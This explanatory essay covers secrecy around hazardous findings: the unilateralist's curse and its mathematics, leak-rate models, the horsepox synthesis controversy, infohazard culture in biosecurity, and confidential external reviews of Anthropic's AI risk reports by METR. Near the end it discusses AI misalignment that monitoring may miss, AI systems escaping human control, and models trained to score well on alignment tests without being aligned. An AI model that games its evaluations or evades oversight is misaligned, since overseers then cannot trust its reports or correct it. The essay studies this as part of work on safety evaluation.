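One objection to weighing benefit against harm is that nobody knows how large either is. Two groups of scientists disagreed about this problem in 2014, after accidents at US government laboratories. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the risks and benefits of such research are hard to assess accurately because its results are often unexpected.

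Experience in software supports the second group on this point. Lbath and colleagues had more than 300,000 public records of flaws, and still could not tell whether defenders were keeping up or attackers were not yet using AI widely. Estimates in biology are based on only a handful of attacks and accidents.

A guess can still be good enough if every plausible value leads to the same decision. In the illustrative example, someone choosing between the small team and vetted defenders only needs to know whether the yearly risk of sharing is below 2 per cent. But sometimes plausible values lead to different decisions. If the yearly risk under secrecy could be anything from 0.3 to 3 per cent, the total over four years could be anything from 1.2 to 11.5 per cent, and secrecy could be either the best of the three choices or the worst.

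Better information might help where more arithmetic will not, and Lewis and colleagues consider information that clarifies a hazard very valuable. With botulinum toxin H, a few tests in other laboratories answered the main question at much less risk than publishing the sequence. Mousepox was harder because settling the question would have required altering smallpox itself. When the only way to measure a danger is to create it, the decision has to rest on how bad the worst case would be and how easily someone else could bring it about.

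## How the number of people who hold a secret affects what happens to it

A laboratory achieves little by keeping a dangerous result secret if another laboratory publishes the same result. Any one person who knows a secret can reveal it, even if most of the others judge it well. The chance that someone will misjudge the danger, or leak the secret by accident or out of anger, therefore grows with the number of people who know. But restricting a secret to very few people also limits the advice a group can get.

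### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, a harmful act happens too often, because the most optimistic of them decides. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and illustrates it with Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to hunt in 1859. He reportedly said that they "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one who underestimated the danger to give the country its most hated pest. The paper suggests that the curse may also apply to *The Progressive*, the magazine that published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in 1979.

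The curse resembles a known problem in auctions. When several companies bid on an oil field, the highest bid usually comes from one that has overestimated the field's value, so the winner pays too much. The winner bears that loss, whereas the harm from a mistaken disclosure falls mostly on other people.

Suppose N people each consider publishing the same finding. Publication has a true value to the world, V*, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Nobody knows V*, so each person estimates it and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals V* plus a random error that is independent of everyone else's.

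Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. When V* is negative, a person holds back if their error is too small to make the harm look like a benefit, which happens with probability F(−V*). All N people hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, so at least one publishes with probability 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose that V* is −1 and that the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so a typical error is about as large as the harm. F(1) is then about 0.84, so one person would publish with a probability of 16 per cent. The chance that at least one person publishes is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 per cent, with five people and 99 per cent with 25.

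Nobody in this example is selfish or biased towards publishing. The highest estimate determines what happens, and it becomes more exaggerated as the group grows, even though the average estimate becomes more accurate. The problem is much smaller when the harm is obvious. If V* were −3, the chance that any of 25 people would publish would be about 3 per cent. The curse therefore matters most for decisions on which reasonable people could disagree.

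### Four ways for five people to decide

The same five people could agree on a different rule. The table compares four rules for a harmful act (V* = −1) and an equally beneficial one (V* = +1).

| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One appointed person decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

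Majority voting works well because at least three of the five have to make the same mistake. Appointing one person to decide is worse than voting but far better than letting any member act alone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards action, although few groups would accept it.

Requiring everyone to agree almost eliminates harmful acts, but it blocks good acts as often as letting anyone act alone permits harmful ones. This reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic member now decides instead of the most optimistic. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto its resolutions. Their vetoes often reflect national interests, but some may reflect an honest mistake about the common good. A research group that lets any reviewer veto a publication would also suppress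 many useful warnings.

Unanimity can still be the right rule when the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit. If harmful and beneficial proposals were equally common, unanimity would beat a majority vote at the error rates in the table only when wrongly acting did at least about 18 times as much damage as wrongly holding back. A finding that could help someone cause a pandemic might meet that condition, but most findings in biology would not.

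### The principle of conformity

People who can act alone often have no agreed rule. Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity for these cases. They advise each person to "reduce your likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse, and they describe three ways of doing this.

The most direct approach is collective deliberation, in which people share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may reveal that the optimist has overlooked something, or that everyone else has. But people who hold a secret may not know who else holds it, and they may still disagree after a full discussion. They may also disagree about whether to share the evidence at all, since a researcher cannot consult strangers about a dangerous method without telling them about it.

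A second approach, called meta-rationality, requires no communication. Each person reasons that their decision matters only if everyone else holds back, and that in this case their estimate of the action's value is probably too high. They should therefore act only if their estimate exceeds a threshold above zero. The best threshold is 0.54 for two people and about 1 for four.

For four people facing a harmful act with V* = −1, a threshold of 1 reduces the chance that someone acts from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. However, it also raises the chance that nobody performs a good act with V* = +1 from almost zero to about 6 per cent. These thresholds rest on the assumptions that beneficial and harmful acts are equally common, that their values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that people's errors are independent and of the same typical size. Everyone must also know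 all this, know how many others could act, and expect them to follow the same rule, but someone who has just made a dangerous discovery seldom knows how many other laboratories have made it.

The third approach is moral deference, in which people keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues summarise it as "comply in action, defy in thought". People could defer to existing laws and customs, or hold a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety. They agreed on guidelines the next year at a conference at Asilomar in California. People who cannot communicate could imagine how a vote would go, although they might overestimate how many others agree with them.

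A group needs independent opinions to vote well. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) examines mathematical models of scientific communities, and its case studies suggest that conformity sometimes leads scientists to worse beliefs. Deferring to national law has a limit when the danger crosses borders, because if each country sets its own rules, the most permissive country decides for the rest.

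### Whether careful reasoners escape the curse

The free-for-all result depends on people naively following their own estimates. The objection that sensible people would allow for the curse, and so avoid it, is partly right.

In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) give the example of a signal light. Each person privately sees either a green light, which favours acting, or a red one, which does not, and the light is right 75 per cent of the time. Suppose 15 people each see their own light, and publication is equally likely to be good or bad. If everyone who sees green publishes, a harmful finding gets out 99 per cent of the time.

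A careful person who sees green would notice that her choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent. If each of them would have published after seeing green, their silence means they saw 14 red lights, which outweigh her one green light. She should therefore stay silent. But if everybody reasons this way, she can no longer infer anything about the lights from the others' silence, and her green light is again a good reason to publish.

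The group can escape this circle if each person publishes only some of the time. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out the mathematics in 1998 for juries that must agree unanimously. In this example, their mathematics implies that a person who sees green should publish about 15 per cent of the time. A harmful finding then gets out 43 per cent of the time, and the group withholds a good one 18 per cent of the time.

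Careful reasoning therefore keeps the risk from approaching certainty as the group grows. With these lights, the risk would stay near 42 per cent however many people joined. That is still a poor result, because a simple majority vote among the same 15 people would choose wrongly less than 2 per cent of the time. Careful reasoning is also harder in practice than in the example. Companies that bid in many auctions can learn from their losses how far to lower their bids, but a researcher may face only one such decision in a career.

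### Whether acting alone has mostly done good

A more serious objection to a principle of conformity is that mavericks and dissidents often achieved what people now regard as progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and also that it is unclear whether universal conformity would have made the world better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, goes much further. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the loss of funding already discourage dissent, so a principle of conformity would slow progress even more. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands.

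Some of these examples do not fit the model, which assumes well-meaning colleagues who estimate the common good differently. Tubman's case does not fit because slaveholders were not her well-meaning colleagues. Semmelweis is a better example, because the doctors who rejected his advice presumably wanted their patients to live.

*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) suggests that people may already conform by instinct to about the right degree, in which case a deliberate effort to conform would make them conform too much. This probably varies by occupation. Academic scientists win prizes for being first, which weakens any instinct to hold back. Employees who have signed a confidentiality agreement may lose their jobs by speaking, so they already have more reason to stay silent than a principle of conformity would give them.

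A good historical record may also be partly luck. In their earlier paper, Bostrom and colleagues observe that many separate acts of defiance could amount to a single bet on the benefits of science. If so, humanity has won one large bet rather than thousands of small ones. The record is an especially poor guide to rare catastrophes, because a gamble with a small chance of disaster will usually look like a success.

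In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but argues that institutions often keep the curse under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later tests are meant to catch the dangers. Markets likewise benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think will fail. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies.

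Publishing a hazardous method is more like these exceptions than like testing a drug, because no later stage catches the mistake and the author cannot recall the paper. One can therefore accept that most unilateral action is good and still want unusual restraint in this narrow area. The online essay replies that people already understand the danger in areas that warrant caution, such as weapons technology. That is doubtful, since the scientists who altered mousepox and H5N1 flu disagreed with other experts about how dangerous their results were.

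### When errors are not independent

The calculations so far assume that people make their mistakes independently, but in a small field they often read the same papers and trust the same advisers. One reader commenting on the online essay imagines a large majority who all take their opinion from a single guru. An act the guru favoured would appear to have wide support, although only one person had thought about it.

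Suppose that in the five-person example, half of the variation in each person's error comes from a source that all five share. The chance that someone acting alone publishes a harmful finding falls from 58 to about 41 per cent, because the five behave more like one person. But the chance that a majority wrongly votes to publish rises from 3 to about 11 per cent. If all five made exactly the same error, every rule in the table would fail 16 per cent of the time.

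When experts tend to make the same mistakes, the unilateralist's curse is weaker, but so is its best remedy, a majority vote. A vote among close colleagues may be little better than asking one of them, so a group needs members who would make different mistakes to benefit from voting.

### Horsepox

In 2016 a University of Alberta team led by the virologist David Evans built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, with funding from Tonix Pharmaceuticals. Horsepox does not make people ill, but it is closely related to the smallpox virus, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eliminated it from nature. Only two official collections of smallpox virus remain, in the United States and Russia. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) argued that publishing the method would make it easier for someone to create smallpox without access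 to either collection.

The work became public in stages. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Evans described it at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in November 2016, Tonix issued a press release in March 2017, and the journal *Science* brought it to wide attention that July. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. Inglesby reports that several people in science and public health had written to the publisher to oppose publication, but that an internal committee approved it.

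The University of Alberta's *Creation of synthetic horsepox virus could lead to more effective smallpox vaccine* (2018) said that the team's research could help scientists design viruses to treat cancer as well. Evans also wanted to end an argument about whether anyone could do it. "The world just needs to accept the fact that you can do this," he said, as quoted in Live Science's *People Could Make Smallpox from Scratch in a Lab, Scientists Warn*. Peter Jahrling, a US government virologist, called the demonstration "a terrific service".

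The case for the vaccine was weak. It depended on four claims all being true, and Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, doubts each one: that the modern smallpox vaccine descends from horsepox, that a horsepox vaccine would be safer, that existing vaccines are not safe enough, and that there is demand for another. Newer vaccines already avoided the heart problems Tonix hoped to prevent, and the US government, the only buyer large enough to justify the cost, had said it did not want to fund a new type.

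A few questions beforehand might have made the synthesis unnecessary. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a natural sample of horsepox and later said it would have shared it. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, told NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public (2018) that he would not have been interested in synthesising the virus if he had known he could get a natural sample. He also said the team may not have spent much time on the implications because success seemed unlikely. Evans sat on the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, but according to Inglesby the committee did not hear about the work until the team had finished.

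In February 2018 Gregory Lewis asked whether the horsepox synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse (Lewis (2018), *Horsepox synthesis*). It partly fits, because one team could go ahead whatever other virologists thought, and its members seem to have been more optimistic about the benefits than most outside experts. But the model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, and Tonix also hoped to make money. It is also unknown how many capable laboratories had considered the experiment and rejected it. If nobody else had thought of it, the decision by Evans's team was not an example of the curse, whether it was good or bad.

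The curse fits publication better. As Inglesby notes, many journals may refuse a paper, but its authors need only one to accept it. If each journal had a 20 per cent chance of accepting a paper that nobody should publish, authors willing to try ten journals would have an 89 per cent chance of success. The horsepox paper's two rejections show how little one journal's caution can achieve, but they do not prove that the curse was at work, because leading journals turn down most papers for reasons unrelated to safety.

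Experts still disagree about how much harm the paper did. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which would keep some attackers out. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, from 2026, says that many molecular biologists could follow the method. If that is right, publication also made the curse worse for similar future decisions, because more people could act alone.

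Publishing the horsepox work had some protective effect too, because it led the US government and DNA suppliers to consider stronger checks on orders. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) also calls for better checks, but warns that news coverage of horsepox explained the implications to anyone who had missed them. The public alarm did not last. After Tonix made another relative of smallpox, *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, complained that nobody seemed to care.

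### Leaks

Even if everyone who knows a secret agrees to keep it, the chance of a leak rises with the number of people who know. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. Ten people keeping it for five years adds up to 50 person-years, so the chance of a leak in that time is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent. With a hundred people it is 99 per cent. Cutting each person's annual chance of leaking to a tenth would reduce the risk about as much as telling a tenth as many people.

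Real leaks are often not independent, because people who fear punishment may speak only if others do. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) models a scheme in which people sign a joint disclosure that becomes public only if enough others sign. The scheme needs some committed early signers, an achievable number of required signatures, and an administrator everyone trusts to keep the list private if too few sign. Under such a scheme, a secret can appear safe for years and then come out all at once, with many witnesses to confirm it.

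*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to measure the leak rate. It tests whether huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. Grimes gives the probability of exposure within t years as L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. N is the number of people involved, p is each person's chance of exposing the secret in a year, and φ is the chance that at least one of them does.

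Grimes estimated p from three exposed cases by assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Case | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Estimated chance of exposure per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US internet surveillance (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

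Using the lowest rate, Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5 per cent risk of exposure, or 125 people for a century. At the FBI rate, the five-year limit would be about 42 people. For the hundred people in the earlier example, the risk over five years would be 0.2 per cent at the lowest rate and about 11 per cent at the highest, compared with 99 per cent at the illustrative rate.

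### What the critics found

A reader using the name nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, soon noticed that some of Grimes's graphs showed the total chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes had applied a formula for a constant group to groups whose members die. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction* in March 2016. The main results still held because they assumed a constant group.

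The data are a bigger problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are far too few and that the head counts are guesses. The figure for PRISM was the entire staff of the National Security Agency, though perhaps only hundreds of them knew about the programme. If 300 people knew, the estimated leak rate would be a hundred times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large head counts to be generous to the conspirators. The resulting low leak rate is suitable for arguing against a faked moon landing, but anyone who relied on it to plan a secret could underestimate the risk of a leak.

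Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that Grimes could study only secrets that had come out, which makes leaks look more common than they are. The inflated head counts create a bias in the opposite direction, and nobody can say which bias is larger. Hagen also objects that the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials deceived black men about their syphilis and left them untreated, ran for 40 years, not 25. The researchers published their results in medical journals throughout, so the study was hardly a secret.

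A leak does not always expose a secret. Hagen notes that insiders had described the National Security Agency's surveillance to little effect before Edward Snowden supplied documents in 2013. Hazardous technical information is easier to expose, because a leaked dangerous method needs only one capable reader to test it, whereas a whistleblower has to convince the public. Grimes's estimated leak rates may therefore be too low for this kind of secret, even if the head counts were right.

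### How many people to consult

Consulting more people makes a majority's judgement more reliable, but it also means more people could leak the finding. The table combines both effects for a harmful finding (V* = −1), assuming independent errors, a majority vote and the illustrative leak rate of 1 per cent a year.

| People consulted | Majority wrongly publishes | Someone leaks within five years | Finding gets out either way |
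|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| 5 | 3% | 22% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 36% | 37% |

At this leak rate, consulting more than three people gains little. If each person were a tenth as likely to leak, the best number would be seven, and the total risk would fall to about 5 per cent. If members tended to make the same errors, a smaller group would be better, because adding people who think alike improves the group's judgement less than it raises the risk of a leak. A larger group would look better if the table also included beneficial findings, which a single cautious person would withhold too often.

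The calculation also assumes that everyone consulted learns enough to leak something dangerous. An adviser can often judge a finding from a general description, without the details that would let someone repeat it. For example, without describing any method, Evans's team could have asked the WHO committee whether a natural sample of horsepox existed.

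## What secrecy does to a small group's judgement

Limiting a secret to a few people makes it less likely to leak, but it also means that only those few can notice errors in it. Walther Bothe's mistaken result about graphite misled the German atomic programme partly because the Americans who could have corrected it kept quiet. A group that hides its reasoning from outsiders similarly loses the chance to be corrected by them. Some people in biosecurity think this has happened in their field. AI companies have begun to let selected outsiders examine evidence that the public cannot see.

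### How a closed group goes wrong

A threat model is hard to test even when everyone can read it, because it usually concerns an attack that has never happened. Fermi's group could trust its secret measurement of graphite because it could repeat the experiment, but nobody can run an experiment to find out what terrorists would do with a new technique. The main test of a threat model is criticism from people who know something its author does not. A virologist might know that one step in an imagined attack nearly always fails, but cannot point this out without knowing what the threat model claims.

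Members of a closed group also tend to recruit people they already trust and to read the same private documents. This makes them likely to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them is less reliable. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews with biosecurity experts, one expert complains of a "faulty assumption" that a few people from similar backgrounds will solve the problem if they meet in a room. When this expert entered the field, colleagues were so unwilling to describe the problem that it was hard even to define.

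Newcomers who cannot see the reasons behind a priority can only accept it or leave. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* (Montazeri, 2023) describes a culture of deference among biosecurity researchers in the effective altruism movement. Another researcher told Montazeri that junior people fixate on a "gospel" of a few approved projects, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Montazeri says that staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, controlled efforts to build this community but were too busy to explain how they judged hazards and threats. Publishing this criticism carried some risk, because Open Philanthropy was funding Montazeri's research. If newcomers adopt their seniors' views without hearing the arguments, more people come to hold those views without any new evidence for them.

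Secrecy can also bring status, as Kantrowitz warned about governments. A person known to hold dangerous information can hint at it in an argument, and opponents have no way to reply. In open science, researchers' reputations suffer when colleagues find errors in their work, but colleagues cannot check work they have not seen.

The people responsible for a defence may lack the information too. Companies that sell DNA must judge whether an order is dangerous, but one of the experts told 80,000 Hours that the government gives these companies only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. A company could therefore fill an order that officials would have wanted it to refuse. The expert says this is probably the best argument against withholding information because it is hazardous.

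### Eleven experts on secrecy in biosecurity

80,000 Hours spoke to more than a dozen experts and published 11 answers about managing information hazards. Four of the 11 wanted more openness in general. Several others wanted people to tailor what they say to the audience, for instance by giving details to national security officials and more general warnings to other specialists. One wanted researchers outside government to have a safe way to report a dangerous discovery. Another admitted having no disciplined method.

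Expert 7, the harshest critic, said that a few people had used concern about information hazards to "accumulate a great deal of power and influence" in biosecurity. Expert 7 likes most of these people and keeps the secrets they share, but thinks they make too many mistakes to deserve so much trust, at least on subjects where Expert 7 knows enough to assess their reasoning. Expert 7 suspects that their threat models also contain severe errors, but can't say what they are. It is sensible to judge people's hidden work by the work that can be checked, though this would be unfair to anyone who takes more care over secret work.

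Expert 11 was the most cautious and would disclose information publicly only when there was no other way to reach the intended audience. Expert 11 thinks biosecurity needs more experts but should never be "a populous movement", and worries that merely acknowledging a danger may inspire attackers. Expert 11 compares this to the early 1940s, when even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. The comparison is weak, because that possibility had already been made public in physics journals in 1939.

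Expert 5 shares the sceptics' view that honest accounts deter attackers, and blames exciting stories about plagues made in garages for attracting them. Al-Zawahiri's message gives both experts some support. Expert 9 faced a real decision of this kind over horsepox, and publicised the danger because there were policies that could reduce it and governments were paying too little attention.

The interviews show that established specialists disagree about secrecy and that some think it has distorted their field, but not how common each view is. 80,000 Hours chose people it considered trustworthy, and all were at least in mid-career, so the sample excluded the junior staff whom Expert 7 thinks secrecy harms more. Even if the 11 had been a random sample, one person's complaint would be consistent with anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 41 per cent of the field agreeing. The experts also answered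 a general question, so the others may have had unstated opinions about Expert 7's accusation.

Anonymity allowed people to criticise colleagues and funders on whom their careers may depend, but it also prevents readers from finding out whether Expert 7 is a disinterested observer or a disappointed rival. Montazeri's account of gatekeeping is consistent with the anonymous evidence but may not be independent of it, since both could reflect the same conversations in a small community.

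### Claims that outsiders cannot check

A reader's reply to Montazeri quotes the philosopher David Thorstad, who has argued on his blog that existential risks from biology may be lower than many effective altruists suppose. Thorstad asked senior people in the movement, including some who worked in biosecurity, what exactly the risk was. They told him the details were an information hazard. When he suggested taking their concerns to a leading government health agency or the CIA for independent evaluation, they refused that too. One said they understood why he could not believe them without an argument, and could live with that.

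The refusal to tell Thorstad is weak evidence about whether the hidden case was good, because people would probably turn away a sceptical blogger whether their case was strong or weak. The refusal to consult an agency is more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks the hidden case is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that people refuse confidential review 30 per cent of the time when their case is strong and 60 per cent when it is weak. The refusal then lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that the case is strong from 50 to 33 per cent. The change should be smaller if those who refused had good reason to think that the agency would leak or misuse the information.

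This kind of uncertainty makes it hard to compare biological risks with others. Another reply to Montazeri cites a forecasting tournament in which specialists put the chance of human extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 1 per cent, while forecasters with good records put it at 0.01 per cent. The specialists may know something alarming that they could not tell the forecasters, or people who are already alarmed may be more likely to become specialists. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right while the specialists keep their reasons private.

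Officials need to be able to examine the reasons for expensive policies. Montazeri estimates that powered respirators for 1 per cent of the world's population would cost $40 billion, at $500 each. They last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost around $8 billion a year, excluding storage. A government would want to know what kind of pathogen made the respirators necessary and why ordinary masks would fail, but advocates are most reluctant to discuss these details.

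One reader answered that advocates should give the least hazardous reason that supports a policy. The danger of natural pandemics justifies stockpiling basic equipment, and the danger of laboratory accidents may justify better respirators. This works well if the safe reason supports the policy on the same scale as the private one. But if advocates want a much larger stockpile because they fear a deliberate attack, the public debate will be about the wrong amount. Officials may also stop trusting advocates who seem to be holding something back. One of Montazeri's mentors thought such a backlash had already begun.

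Montazeri proposed a manual on what counts as hazardous, a hotline that newcomers could text for advice, and a secure online forum with controlled membership. Tessa Alexanian, who had already co-written guidance for reading groups, said that some people might find that guidance too encouraging of secrecy, while others might worry that so much advice about caution would draw attention to dangerous information. A manual or a hotline would help people who are afraid to say anything, but newcomers would still have to accept someone else's judgement. The forum would improve threat models more, because its members could criticise them. However, more people would be able to leak them, and the organisers might admit mainly people who already shared their views.

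People in biosecurity sometimes stay silent for reasons other than information hazards. Expert 8 says that people avoid accusing countries of having biological weapons programmes mostly because they want to work with those countries later. The head of biosecurity grants at Effective Giving, a philanthropic organisation, told Montazeri that it could share more if it overcame ordinary obstacles such as lack of time, public relations and the feelings of future donors. A group that called all of these "information hazards" would conceal that it was avoiding inconvenience, and would discourage people from questioning its silence.

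### Letting trusted outsiders look

Some claims are still unsafe to publish, and an expert may be right to refuse to explain one to a blogger. The public might be able to rely on such a claim anyway if an independent person has examined it in confidence. The people who turned down Thorstad's suggestion rejected this option, but several AI companies tried it in 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done much of this work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. METR was able to state that the report noted every redaction by the companies that was important to its conclusions.

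In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because its own tests had since found limits in the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research. A confidential review can therefore catch mistakes that insiders miss, although in this case part of the evidence that persuaded METR was public.

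A harder case followed in October. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment throughout their behaviour. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's staff read an internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

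A member of the public who read only Anthropic's version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues corrected this impression without publishing the examples, but could not show how much weaker the monitoring was than that version suggested. Someone who thinks METR is too easily alarmed cannot check whether the examples justify its opinion.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Such a right ought to make readers suspicious of favourable reviews, since harsh ones might never appear. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says it did not change any of its own conclusions during publication. The published review contained criticism, which is some evidence that Anthropic was not using the veto to protect its reputation.

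### The redactions in November

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it "could be useful to malicious actors" and some was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Instead, evaluators would see the evidence and report their conclusions.

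The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and accepted no payment. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

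The public text shows that the estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's best guess is that AI assistance causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but readers cannot see most of what persuaded METR. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

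Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The motive could be commercial or safety-related, since faster progress elsewhere might leave less time to make the technology safe. An executive may also sincerely believe that what is good for the company is good for humanity, which makes the two motives harder to separate.

The August risk report is a better clue because something is known about both the public and private versions. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used the private figures to calculate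 an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators.

It is hard to see how an attacker or a competitor could have used that admission of uncertainty. The public version sounded more certain than the private one on a question that affected the company's safety policy, though it was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Companies that withhold dangerous details could still publish how unsure they are.

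On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), calling the information "highly commercially sensitive" and useful to other developers. White acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

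Byrne replied the same day that a company with reasons not to publish information can still give it to a committee in confidence (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and said that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. That does not quite follow, since keeping information from competitors could itself be a safety measure. But the committee is not building an AI model, so another refusal would need a different justification. Anthropic could reasonably cite the risk that politicians or their staff would leak the report, but it would then have to explain why safer arrangements, such as reading it in a secure room, would not work.

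### What readers can conclude from a review they cannot inspect

Readers who trust METR's honesty can conclude that people outside Anthropic examined the evidence and thought the risk was low for now. They can also see how much that conclusion depends on hidden evidence, because METR had the right to say whether its findings relied significantly on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without this right, a heavily redacted review might look complete.

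The more often a reviewer approves wrong claims, the less a favourable review should raise confidence in a claim. Suppose a reader thinks a company's safety claim is 70 per cent likely to be right, and the reviewer approves 90 per cent of correct claims. If the reviewer also approves 20 per cent of wrong claims, approval raises the reader's confidence to 91 per cent. If the reviewer shares the company's assumptions and approves 60 per cent of wrong claims, approval raises it to only 78 per cent.

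When a review's evidence is hidden, readers have to judge these error rates from the reviewer's other work, as Expert 7 did with secretive colleagues. METR's record is encouraging because it has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence in three reviews, while agreeing each time that the risk was low. METR has not yet shown whether it would recognise a high risk, and Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect one. White's statement that Anthropic broadly agrees with the November assessment adds little support, because the company and METR were interpreting the same data and may have missed the same problems.

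Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that trusted evaluators can substitute for public scrutiny while the science is so immature. A financial auditor can keep a company's accounts private because the rules for checking them are public and well established. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Evaluators therefore have to invent the standard as well as apply it, and other researchers cannot improve that standard without seeing the evidence behind it.

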